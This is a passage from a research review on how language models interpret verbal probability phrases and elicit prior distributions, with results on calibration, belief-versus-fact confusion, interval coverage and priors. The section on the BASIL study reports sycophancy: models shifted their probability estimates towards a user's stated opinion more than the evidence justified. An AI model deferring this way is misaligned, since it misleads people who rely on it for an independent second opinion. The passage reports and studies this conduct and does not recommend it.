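VOCAL also pulls the values of similarly spelled phrases slightly towards each other, to steady the values of rare phrases. It measures similarity by shared three-character sequences, so it treats "likely" as closer to "unlikely" than to "very likely". This effect is weak, but it is another reason not to treat the values as definitions.

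These values depend on whether the model's answers were right, so they don't contradict Petridis and colleagues, who asked what a phrase means. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) uses a similar measure, the accuracy of a model's answers that contain a phrase, and warns that this is not the usual interpretation of the phrase.

A model could still use "likely" consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. They then assigned each phrase the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it.

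These values matched the model's confidence fairly well within one set of questions but less well across sets. For GPT-5, a phrase's value differed from the confidence in individual sentences by an average of 11 points when both came from the same set and 26 points when they came from different sets. The phrases' values were also close together, so the choice of phrase gave little information about how confident the model was. A model that interprets a speaker's "likely" as 70% may therefore use the word itself at quite different levels of confidence.

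### Choosing words for a forecast

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the reverse task, turning a distribution into words. It gave nine models 100 numbers drawn from a Beta distribution, presented as forecasts of an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

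The researchers scored the models on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. A model that always gave the same phrase would never get the order wrong, so the researchers lowered the score of any model that left phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood. The others, mostly small open models, scored between 0.18 and 0.78. This ranking broadly agrees with the round-trip results, where GPT-5.4 did well and many small models did badly.

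This score depends only on order, so the researchers also compared the models' choices with official probability ranges. GPT-5.4's choices were off by an average of 8 points, while most other models' choices were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine models chose phrases that were, on average, too strong for the numbers, though GPT-5.4 overshot by only 1 point.

That can be consistent with Petridis and colleagues' finding that models read "likely" as a higher probability than people do, because the standards of comparison differ. A model that reads the word this way should save it for higher probabilities and so understate them. But the middle of the IPCC's range for "likely" is 83%, whereas people average about 66%. A model that used "likely" for 75% would overstate the probability by the IPCC's standard and understate it by people's average.

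Models did much worse at describing certainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no other model scored higher. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however wide the distribution was. This suggests they may also struggle with elicitation, where a model has to turn a phrase such as "quite confident" into the spread of a distribution. The evidence is only indirect, because no model had to interpret such a phrase.

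The test may also have made the models look worse than they are. The distributions had a+b between 50 and 950, so even the widest had a standard deviation of only about 7 points. A reasonable person might call all of them fairly certain and lose marks for not using "completely uncertain". A model that used only three of the seven phrases could not score above 0.56, even if its ordering was perfect.

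The researchers also ranked certainty by a+b, which only partly determines a distribution's spread. With a+b at 50, a distribution that peaks at 5% is about half as wide as one that peaks at 45%. When they ranked the distributions by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

### One model is not a population

GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it was given the same forecast. In Petridis and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and several other large models also gave almost every phrase except "possible" nearly the same number each time. People have read "likely" as anything from 50% to 95%.

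This is partly because a survey compares different people, whereas prompting GPT-5.4 ten times is more like asking one person ten times. Still, the model learned from text by many writers, so in principle it could reproduce some of their variety.

Later training seems to remove much of this variety. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that these judges prefer conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. Users can raise a model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose less probable words more often. But according to research cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), this can't restore the variety lost in training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that some models vary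 too much instead.

Models also tend to give a typical answer even when the prompt describes a particular person. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, described each of 14,000 people from a European survey to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and had the models answer 15 questions about attitudes as that person. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answers. Answers varied little when the prompts were repeated, with variation equal to about 12% of the variation between people that the profiles didn't explain. None of the questions involved probability phrases, but a model might well treat "likely" the same way and give the number a typical speaker means by it.

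A typical reading is a sensible guess if nothing is known about the speaker, but it can still be well off. If speakers' meanings have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a model that always answers m has an average squared error of

(m − μ)² + σ².

Suppose the probabilities people mean by "likely" average 66%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that always answers 71% has a typical error of √(25 + 100) = 11.2 points. Removing its 5-point upward bias would reduce the error only to 10 points, because the rest comes from differences between speakers. Repeating the prompt wouldn't help, because getting the same answer ten times shows only that the model is consistent, and the speaker may have meant a different number.

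The error can be much larger for a particular speaker. Ballon imagines a doctor who writes that serious side effects from a vaccine are "unlikely" and means a chance of 1% or 2%. A model that assigned the word 20% would match the average for people almost exactly, but its number would be at least ten times what the doctor meant.

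## Does a model's own opinion change how it reads someone else's?

A model could use facts about vaccines to get closer to what Ballon's doctor meant by "unlikely". Serious side effects are rare, so a reader who knows this would guess that the doctor meant well below 20%. But if the doctor thought such side effects were fairly common, using the same facts would move the model's estimate away from the doctor's belief, even though the estimate might be more accurate about the actual risk.

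The main evidence comes from models that are now more than two years old. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly et al., 2024) opens with an example from June 2024, in which ChatGPT was asked to write headlines for two similar passages about scientists who believed a claim was "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". When asked directly, ChatGPT agreed with the first claim and disagreed with the second.

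### Statements that nobody could check

To measure this effect, Belem and colleagues first tested how people read the phrases when they have no opinion on the subject. They wrote 60 statements that an outsider couldn't check, for example that someone's boss owns a blue car. They combined these with random names and 14 phrases, in the form "[name] believes it is [phrase] that [statement]". Each of 94 people in the United States read 28 such sentences, two for each phrase, and estimated how probable the speaker considered each statement, in steps of 5 points.

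Ten models answered similar questions between April and June 2024. For each phrase, the researchers scored them by proportional agreement, which is the share of people's answers that match the model's answer. GPT-4 scored 61% for "almost certain" because 61% of people's answers matched its number. People disagree much more about most phrases, so the highest possible average score over the 14 phrases is only 27.6%.

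Individual people averaged 17.6%, and seven of the ten models did significantly better. Part of their advantage comes from consistently giving the typical reading, which doesn't mean they understand a particular speaker. Suppose 40% of people read a phrase as 70%, 30% read it as 65% and 30% read it as 75%. A person picked at random has an expected score of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, while a model that always answers 70% scores 0.40.

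### True and false facts

Belem and colleagues then used 60 statements based on easy trivia questions, half true and half false. In one pair, the true statement is that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and the false one is that Tintoretto did. If a speaker believes that either statement is "likely", the probability assigned to it should be about the same, because the question is about the speaker's belief. A new group of 89 people answered these questions.

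The researchers used the truth of each statement as a stand-in for the model's opinion. To check this, they asked four models whether the statements were true. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly judged all the true statements and at least 93% of the false ones. The other two models correctly judged at least 83% of each.

Agreement with the original human readings fell for every model:

| | Uncheckable statements | True or false facts | Change |
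|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 17.6% | 16.7% | −0.9 |
| Average of ten models | 19.3% | 15.0% | −4.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 25.4% | 21.3% | −4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 22.1% | −2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6% | 18.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 15.2% | −3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | −7.7 |

The six models with the highest agreement gave lower numbers to false statements than to true statements with the same phrases, by 7.0 points on average. The gap was much smaller for people.

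Averaging over true and false statements can hide this bias because the two errors partly cancel. GPT-4's average answer for a phrase differed from people's average by 4.6 points on statements nobody could check and by only 3.8 points on factual ones, even though its agreement with people was lower on the factual ones.

### How large is the bias?

The gap depended heavily on the phrase. It was 49.5 points for "possible" but averaged 5.7 for "uncertain", with most models close to that average. If these figures cover the same six models and all 14 phrases count equally, "possible" contributes 49.5/14 = 3.5 points, or half of the average gap. The other 13 phrases would then have an average gap of 3.7 points. The large gap for "possible" makes sense because the word has no stable value, so a reader has to choose one.

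Belem and colleagues ran a second test with 400 statements based on school science questions. Every model except Gemma 2B, the smallest, again gave significantly higher numbers to true statements, with gaps from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B. The researchers describe these gaps as smaller than those in the main test, which seems inconsistent with the average gap of 7 points there.

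The gap also depended on how the researchers extracted each model's answer. In the main test, they took the model's single most probable number. When they used the probabilities of all the likely numbers instead, the gaps on the trivia facts were 11 points for GPT-4o, 12 for GPT-4 and 28 for ChatGPT. The direction of the bias is therefore well supported for these models, but its size is uncertain.

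The prompt is unlikely to be the cause. It asked for the probability "from [name]'s perspective" and included two solved examples. In the examples for the trivia facts, both speakers were right. One thought it impossible that the Sun orbits the Earth, and the other was certain that all metals conduct electricity. These examples might have taught the models to answer with the truth, but the answers of the three OpenAI models barely changed when the researchers tried versions in which one or both speakers were wrong.

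### When a reader should use the subject matter

Taking the subject into account isn't always a mistake. Suppose "possible" means 20% to half of speakers and 60% to the other half, and nothing else is known about who is speaking. Most people hold roughly correct beliefs about easy facts. If four in five of those who call a true statement "possible" mean 60%, and four in five of those who call a false one "possible" mean 20%, the best readings are

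0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% for a true statement, and

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% for a false one.

People also make this kind of adjustment. Ulmer and colleagues note that people read the same phrase differently for common and rare events. Some of the gap in how a model reads true and false statements may therefore reflect a sensible guess about the speaker.

That defence works only for a speaker who resembles everyone else. It also doesn't explain why the models' gap was so much larger than people's, even though both read the same sentences and neither knew anything about the speakers. Belem and colleagues conclude that the models were confusing their own beliefs with the speaker's.

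### Do newer models still do this?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Duan and colleagues mention the finding but do not retest it. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models but left out speakers and statements to study the phrases alone. The bias may have shrunk or disappeared since 2024, but the evidence is indirect.

The closest later test asked about beliefs without using probability phrases. James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). On questions about what a named person believed ("Mary believes that…"), a false belief lowered accuracy by 15.5% in the older models but only 1.6% in the newer ones, GPT-4o (May 2024) and later.

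Beliefs stated in the first person ("I believe that…") were much harder for models to recognise. The newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and they often corrected the user instead. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the newer models recognised 95% of named people's false beliefs but only 62.6% of the user's own.

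The result for named people is encouraging, since Belem and colleagues also used names. But recognising that Mary holds a belief is easier than judging how strongly she holds it. GPT-4o, one of the newer models in this study, still had an 11-point gap between true and false statements in one version of Belem and colleagues' test.

More recent models also sometimes assume that other people have the same information as the model. The post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun of FANToM, a test of who knows what in a conversation that people join and leave. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly for 67.4% of scenes, compared with 87.5% for people and 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. In one error, Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the whole conversation, assumed that a man who joined late knew a story told before he arrived. Some of the remaining errors came from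 flawed questions, so the real gap between models and people may be smaller.

### When the model adopts the speaker's view

A speaker's opinion can also change the model's own judgement. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model agrees more than the evidence justifies. Sycophancy is hard to measure because an opinion can itself be evidence, so a model that raises its estimate after hearing that someone expects an outcome may be updating sensibly.

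Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by asking for the same probability in three ways. The prompt mentions no opinion, or the opinion of a named third person, or the same opinion introduced with "I believe". An unknown user's opinion should count for about as much as an unknown third person's. They therefore treat any extra movement as sycophancy, and measure it as a change in log odds:

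log[p_I / (1 − p_I)] − log[p_name / (1 − p_name)].

Here p_I is the model's probability after it is given the user's opinion, and p_name is its probability after it is given the third person's. The questions, such as how an unfinished conversation would end or whether an action was moral, had no certain answer.

All six models tested moved further towards the user's opinion than towards the third person's. If a model's estimate was 50% without any opinion, the average shift towards the user's opinion would take it to 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 60% for GPT-4o-mini and 76% for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. About four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was the third person's, so most of it may have been ordinary updating. Almost all of Llama 3.2 1B's shift came from the word "I".

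Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on answers that fitted Bayes' rule well. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. So the model still followed opinions, but whose they were made less difference.

BASIL asks for the model's own judgement, so it doesn't test how well the model reads a speaker or whether its estimates are accurate. Deferring to the speaker does no harm if the task is only to translate a belief, but it is a problem when the model is supposed to provide a second opinion. Suppose an expert says 80%, and the model would say 50% on its own but says 60% after reading the expert's view. Averaging the two gives 70% instead of 65%, because the expert's opinion has counted twice. The two sources also seem to agree more than they do.

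### The expert who disagrees

The findings of Belem and colleagues suggest a particular danger for elicitation, though nobody has tested it directly. As a rough approximation, suppose the model's reading is a weighted average of two beliefs:

reading = (1 − w) × speaker's belief + w × model's belief.

The error is then w times the difference between the two beliefs. The model therefore reads an expert who shares the common opinion with almost no error, and the error grows the more an expert disagrees with that opinion. When a statement changes from false to true, the model's belief goes from near 0% to near 100%, so a 7-point gap implies w is about 0.07.

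Even a weight of 0.07 on the model's own opinion matters for rare events. If an engineer gives a failure a 2% chance and the model's own estimate is 60%, the model's reading of the engineer is 0.93 × 2% + 0.07 × 60% ≈ 6%, three times what the engineer meant. For the word "possible", the weight w would be about one half.

Consulting more experts and pooling their beliefs wouldn't remove the error if one model translates all their statements, because it pulls every reading towards the same opinion. The experts would also seem to disagree less than they do. This is especially unfortunate because people often consult an expert when they suspect that the common view is wrong or out of date. A dissenting belief may be mistaken, but it adds more to the record than a repeat of the model's opinion.

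Earlier tests of faithfulness could easily have missed this effect. In Huang's coin experiment, Gemini had no information about the coin that could conflict with the speaker's statement. In AutoElicit, the expert's sentences agreed with the model's existing priors.

### Keeping the two beliefs apart

A model's own knowledge may improve a forecast, for example when an expert has overlooked half the literature, and Huang's method is partly meant to draw on that knowledge. It is better to obtain separate distributions for the expert's belief and the model's, then combine them with a weight that the user chooses. A single blended answer hides how much weight each source received, and the evidence on "possible" suggests that this weight may change with the speaker's choice of words.

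A prompt for the speaker's distribution should make clear that it is asking about the speaker's belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested open Qwen2.5 models on short texts in which a character believed an object was one colour but it was really another. When the question didn't specify belief or reality, the models tended to give the real colour. Similarly, if a prompt describes the view of an expert named Maria and then asks "How likely is failure?", the model may give its own estimate instead of hers. Asking "What probability does Maria give to failure?" is safer.

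Changing "I think" to "Maria thinks" may also help, since the newer models handled named people's false beliefs much better. However, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 open models, reports that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief to someone when the text uses "thinks". Belem and colleagues already used names and asked for the speaker's perspective, so clear wording alone was not enough in 2024.

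A stronger step is to hide the subject from the model. The prompt can replace "the vaccine causes serious side effects" with "outcome A" and keep the speaker's phrases and numbers. The model then has no opinion about the outcome to mix in, much as it had none about the colour of a stranger's car. However, this also removes context that sometimes helps to show what a speaker means, as with the doctor's "unlikely". If the prompts with and without the subject give very different numbers, the simplest remedy is to ask the speaker for a number.

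To get the model's own distribution, the user should start a separate conversation that includes the subject and the evidence but not the expert's opinion. This prevents the double counting described above. The user can then compare the two distributions before pooling them. If the expert's centres on 2% and the model's on 60%, finding out why they differ is probably more useful than any average of the two.

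## How accurate are the distributions when the model adds its own knowledge?

A second opinion from a model is useful only if it is accurate, which researchers can test by asking the model about quantities they can measure. These tests also matter for translating stated beliefs, because the model has to fill in whatever a description leaves out, usually the spread. For example, the geyser description gave only "moderate" variability, so Gemini had to supply the standard deviation of 6 minutes itself. The tests don't show whether a model translates beliefs faithfully, because nobody has stated a belief in them.

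In these tests, models usually got the direction of an effect right, and the larger models' best guesses were often reasonable. The spreads were much less reliable. Most were too narrow, and a few were far too wide. A prior with a bad spread can make predictions worse than having no prior.

### Intervals that usually miss

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about personality traits, health, jobs and pay. One question asked what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models had to give a best estimate and a 95% interval for each. The researchers calculated the true answers from survey data and aimed for figures that do not appear in published sources, so that the models couldn't recall them.

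The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Human experts also give intervals that are too narrow, but the lowest coverage that O'Hagan suggests for them is about 65%. If the models' errors followed a normal curve, intervals with 44% coverage would need to be 3.4 times as wide to reach 95%, and intervals with 9% coverage would need to be 17 times as wide.

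Larger models did better. Coverage was 43% for Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's best estimates were typically off by about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Haiku.

The distributions were sometimes inaccurate partly because they were centred on the wrong value. On questions from NHANES, an American health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to low estimates when they lack information about how common a condition is.

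The wording of the questions may also have contributed. One published example asks for a "95% confidence interval" for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness". A model may have reported a survey's sampling error, which is small for a large survey, instead of its own uncertainty. GPT-4o may have done the same with correlations. The example also doesn't define "extremely high", whereas a SHELF facilitator would have defined it before asking for a number. Many of the models' unusable replies were requests for clarification.

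### Correcting the intervals

Hobor and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the nine models that could reason at length before answering. Across all nine, more effort made the intervals somewhat wider but did not significantly improve accuracy or coverage. GPT-5.2's typical error did fall, from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner seemed to do better at low effort only because they answered fewer and easier questions. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions, mostly because it used up its text allowance on reasoning.

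Web search made the estimates worse in a small trial with 25 questions from each dataset. Models came closer to the truth with search than without it on only 40% of the questions. The typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but that could have been chance. The researchers suggest that search results interfere with what a strong model already knows. Another possibility is that searching for an unpublished figure tends to turn up one for a different group of people.

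A statistical correction called conformal prediction worked much better. It relies on questions whose answers are already known. For each model and dataset, Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the replies and divided the error in each by the width of its interval. Suppose a model estimates 20%, with an interval from 18% to 22%, and the truth is 30%. The error is 10 points and the interval is 4 points wide, so the ratio is 2.5. The method then finds a ratio q that about 95% of these replies do not exceed, and replaces every other interval with

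estimate ± q × original width.

The corrected interval extends q times the original width on each side of the estimate. If q is 2.5, an interval from 38% to 42% becomes 30% to 50%, which is five times as wide. In the study, q was typically between 2 and 5, which made the new intervals 4 to 10 times as wide as the old ones, not 2 to 5 times as the paper states. Coverage on the remaining 70% of replies rose to nearly 95% in most cases.

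To guarantee 95% coverage, the correction needs at least 19 similar questions with known answers, although the paper recommends a minimum of 15. With 30, q is the largest of the 30 ratios, so one bad reply determines the width of every other interval. The corrected intervals are also symmetrical, so they can include impossible values, such as percentages below zero.

Conformal prediction makes intervals more accurate, but it can make them less faithful. If a program applied it to the woman who is almost certain that her bent coin is close to fair, her interval would widen because people like her are often wrong. The wider interval would no longer represent what she believes.

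### How much data is a model's estimate worth?

A distribution with a poor spread can still contain useful information. *OpenEstimate*, from October 2025, measures how much by comparing models' estimates with estimates from a few real cases. Its 178 quantities come from records of salaries, company finances and Americans' health. Most are averages for narrow groups, such as adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. The researchers defined these groups with up to three randomly chosen conditions, and few of the averages are likely to have appeared in print.

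The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The table shows results for OpenAI's o4-mini. The first two columns show how often the model's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from 5 or 30 random cases. The last two show how often combining the model's prior with the same cases was more accurate than using the cases alone.

| | Model beats 5 cases | Model beats 30 cases | Prior improves on 5 cases | Prior improves on 30 cases |
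|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 9% | 71% | 71% |
| Company finances | 51% | 51% | 70% | 82% |
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% | 50% |

For salaries, o4-mini's estimate was as accurate as one based on fewer than five job postings. For health, it was as accurate as one based on between 10 and 20 patients. Using the model's estimate as a prior usually helped, even when the estimate was poor on its own.

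The distributions tended to be too narrow for company finances and health, and too wide for salaries. For health, a model's wider distributions generally had larger errors, so the width was a useful warning. This was not reliably true for company finances or salaries. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made little difference, and neither did asking for five quantiles instead of parameters, much as a human facilitator would.

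Even so, these spreads were considerably better than those Hobor and colleagues found in newer models. For salaries and health, the best models' distributions had the true value within two standard deviations of the mean, roughly a 95% interval, more than 80% of the time. Both studies used NHANES and Glassdoor salary data, but *OpenEstimate* told models to express uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals. The questions and models also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a prompt should state exactly what the spread should describe.

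An earlier study found that some priors were no more useful than a very small amount of data. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked older models such as GPT-4 and Mistral 7B for distributions of December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities. They then counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to predict better than the priors did. In many cases it needed only two, the smallest number the method allowed.

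### "Moderately" and "weakly" informative

Language models can turn the same instruction about confidence into very different spreads. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o-mini for a "moderately informative" and a "weakly informative" set of priors for the weights in models that predict heart disease and concrete strength. Every prior in the moderately informative sets had the right direction.

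The researchers compared each prior with the estimate from the full dataset using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a prior gives little probability to the values that the data support. Suppose the data give a weight of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, and the prior is a normal curve centred on zero. The divergence is 4.5 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, 1.2 if it is 0.3 and 2.9 if it is 3. It therefore penalises priors that are too wide, but it penalises narrow priors centred in the wrong place more. The table gives the average divergences, where lower is better.

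| | Moderately informative | Weakly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: Claude | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| Heart disease: Gemini | 4.04 | 1.55 |
| Heart disease: ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 |
| Concrete: Claude | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Concrete: Gemini | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| Concrete: ChatGPT | 22.50 | 3.73 |

For heart disease, all three models assigned more confidence to their moderately informative priors, but Claude's and Gemini's weakly informative priors fitted the data better. Many of ChatGPT's moderately informative priors for concrete were far too narrow, and its weakly informative priors were far too wide.

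ChatGPT and Gemini also centred their weakly informative priors on zero, discarding the directions they had just got right. Claude kept the directions and widened the spread. "Weakly informative" can mean either, so a user who wants a wide distribution around a particular value should say so.

Some of the disagreement may come from the heart disease dataset, in which 46% of people had the disease, far more than in the general population. A prior that was accurate for the population could therefore still conflict with the data. None of the priors significantly improved predictions, which the researchers expected because both datasets were large.

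In an earlier study, six psychology researchers gave distributions for typical effect sizes and correlations in their fields. Selby and colleagues asked language models similar questions and compared the models' priors with the researchers'. For correlations, the two sets of priors had little in common. Telling a model to play an expert in a particular subfield had no noticeable effect. This comparison tests neither faithfulness nor accuracy, because the models were not translating the experts' statements and there were no true values to check against.

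In another test, Selby and colleagues asked for Beta distributions on 25 topics and found that confidence depended more on the model than on the topic. GPT models gave more confident priors than Llama models did. Mistral 7B occasionally returned a value above 1,000 for the parameter a, which is like having already seen a thousand heads in a series of coin flips.

### When does a prior improve an estimate?

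A good prior can greatly reduce how much data needs to be collected. Capstick and colleagues tested their infection priors on private records covering 371 days from 78 people, which the language models could not have seen in training. With those priors, the prediction model reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labelled days, 220 days earlier in the study than with a Normal(0, 1) prior on each weight. On public heart disease data, GPT-3.5-turbo's priors didn't help because many were Normal(0, 1), but those from GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1-32B helped.

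Zou and Liu give a rule that shows how the benefit depends on the spread. For one weight in a prediction model, let d be the distance between the prior's centre and the true weight, and let t be the prior's standard deviation. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each observation and n the number of observations. Without a prior, the expected squared error of the estimate is s²/n. With the prior, it is

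(s⁴d² + n s²t⁴) / (s² + n t²)².

The part with d comes from the prior's wrong centre and the rest comes from noise in the data. The prior does at least as well as no prior when

n(d² − 2t²) ≤ s².

With s = 1 and d = 0.6, if t is 0.1, then d² − 2t² is 0.34, and the prior helps only while n is below 1/0.34, or about 2.9. If t is 0.3, the limit is about 5.6. If t is 0.5, d² − 2t² is negative, so the prior helps for any number of observations. The table gives the expected squared error in each case.

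| Prior's standard deviation | Helps up to | Error with n = 2 | Error with n = 10 | Error with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n = 2.9 | 0.346 | 0.298 | 0.0925 |
| 0.3 | n = 5.6 | 0.270 | 0.122 | 0.0117 |
| 0.5 | always | 0.216 | 0.080 | 0.0098 |
| No prior | – | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |

All three priors have the same wrong centre. With ten observations, the narrowest prior triples the error, while the widest reduces it by a fifth. The error is lowest when the prior's spread, t, equals the size of the model's actual mistake, d.

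A prior helps at every sample size if the true weight is within about 1.4 of the prior's standard deviations from the prior's centre. For a normal prior with a well-calibrated spread, that happens 84% of the time. The rule assumes that the measurements are uncorrelated. It explains why overconfidence does harm, but users can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular prior because it depends on the true weight, which nobody knows in advance.

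### Letting the data set the spread

The spreads that Zou and Liu got from their models were too erratic to use with confidence. Depending on the problem, nominal 95% intervals contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true weights. One of their remedies is to keep the model's centres and estimate the spread from the data. If the measurements are uncorrelated, the formula is

t² = G − s²/n.

G is the average squared distance between each weight's estimate from the data alone and the model's centre for that weight. Noise alone would make G about s²/n, so a larger value suggests that the centres are wrong. If the formula gives a negative number, t is set to zero and the model's centres stay unchanged.

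With 25 observations and s = 1, for example, s²/n is 0.04. If G is 0.13, then t is 0.3, and each final estimate lies 69% of the way from the model's centre to the value estimated from the data. If the model's guesses are further from the data and G is 0.40, then t is 0.6 and the figure is 90%, so the guesses have less influence on the final estimates.

With five or more weights, this method has a lower expected total error than using no prior, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee does not extend to comparisons with a sensible prior centred on zero. In one test, Zou and Liu generated the true weights at random so that no model could have information about them. With 20 training examples, priors that used the language model's own spreads increased the prediction loss by 0.095 compared with Normal(0, 1). Estimating the spread from the data reduced the increase to 0.023. Mixing the model's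 prior with a more cautious one, weighted by how well each fitted the data, reduced it to 0.010.

This protection slightly increases error when the model's centres are good. On three benchmarks, the model's own spreads gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than spreads set by the data. As with the conformal correction, a spread set by the data no longer reflects anyone's confidence, so it would be a poor record of a speaker's belief.

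### Stronger competition

The main comparison in AutoElicit was with Normal(0, 1), a weak baseline. Statisticians can also centre every prior on zero and choose the spread from the data, which requires no knowledge of the subject. A November 2026 study by Zou and Liu compared priors from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with several classical methods of this kind. On a diabetes dataset with 20 training examples, the error with Opus's prior was 13% lower than with Normal(0, 1), but only 0.8% lower than with the best classical prior.

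The next table shows the results for all four main benchmarks, again with 20 training examples. Gemini supplied the prior for New York and Opus supplied the others.

| | Best classical prior | Language model's prior | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| Californian housing, simulated prices | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
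| Californian housing, real prices | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

Zou and Liu count one clear gain, two marginal gains and one loss. The loss came from a few extreme cases. On test cases within the range of the training data, Opus's prior had a lower error than any classical prior.

The New York result is the most convincing because the sales took place in May and June 2026, after Gemini's training data ended. Gemini can't have memorised them, though it may well have learned from older sales how size and age affect prices. The advantage shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared with 100.

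Hiding the names of the measurements removed the benefit, because Opus then defaulted to Normal(0, 1). When the researchers also forbade priors centred on zero, the priors did worse than the best classical method on 20 of 26 problems. Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers didn't help, because the errors were nearly the same each time.

Zou and Liu also gave Gemini false information. They replaced the names in the New York data with neutral labels and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 rearrangements, the priors followed the descriptions more closely than the columns. One prior from misplaced descriptions gave an error 10% higher than Normal(0, 1) did. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, false descriptions raised the error by up to 53% when the model chose the spreads, but by only 8.6% when the spreads came from the data. These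 results are bad for accuracy but mildly encouraging for faithfulness, since a faithful translation should follow a description even when it is false.

The researchers also tested 18 further problems, using datasets chosen by a rule they wrote down before looking for any. With 20 training examples, Gemini's priors were better than the best classical prior on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They were worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Gemini's priors therefore helped more often than they hurt, but the losses were larger than the gains. Two of the four losses were on artificial datasets whose descriptions did not explain how the data had been generated.

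A simple check did not catch every harmful prior. Zou and Liu rejected the model's centres if zero was closer to a rough estimate from the data. This check rejected the priors for the two artificial datasets but accepted a prior that raised the error by 17.5% on an air quality dataset. Letting the data determine the spread reduced that increase to 4.3%. The mixture of priors was the safest choice. Across 40 combinations of dataset and sample size, its error was at most 7.5% above the best option's, compared with 13.9% for the check.

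All 18 problems used the smaller Gemini model, and Opus might have done better. On breast cancer data, Opus's prior reduced the prediction loss from 0.279 to 0.247, while Gemini's raised it to 0.323.

### Predictions for a different population

Outside knowledge might be especially valuable when the training data come from a different population than the one being predicted, because collecting more of the same data can't fix this. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, tested this on five datasets. In one, they trained a prediction model on heart patients in Cleveland and tested it on patients in Hungary and Switzerland. In another, they trained on cancer deaths in the American South and tested on the rest of the country.

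The researchers used six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with and without extra reasoning. Each setup produced 50 complete sets of weights. The researchers used the average of the 50 as the centre of the prior, and in some cases used the variation among them as its spread. To set the prior's overall strength, they held back parts of the training data and chose the strength that predicted those parts best.

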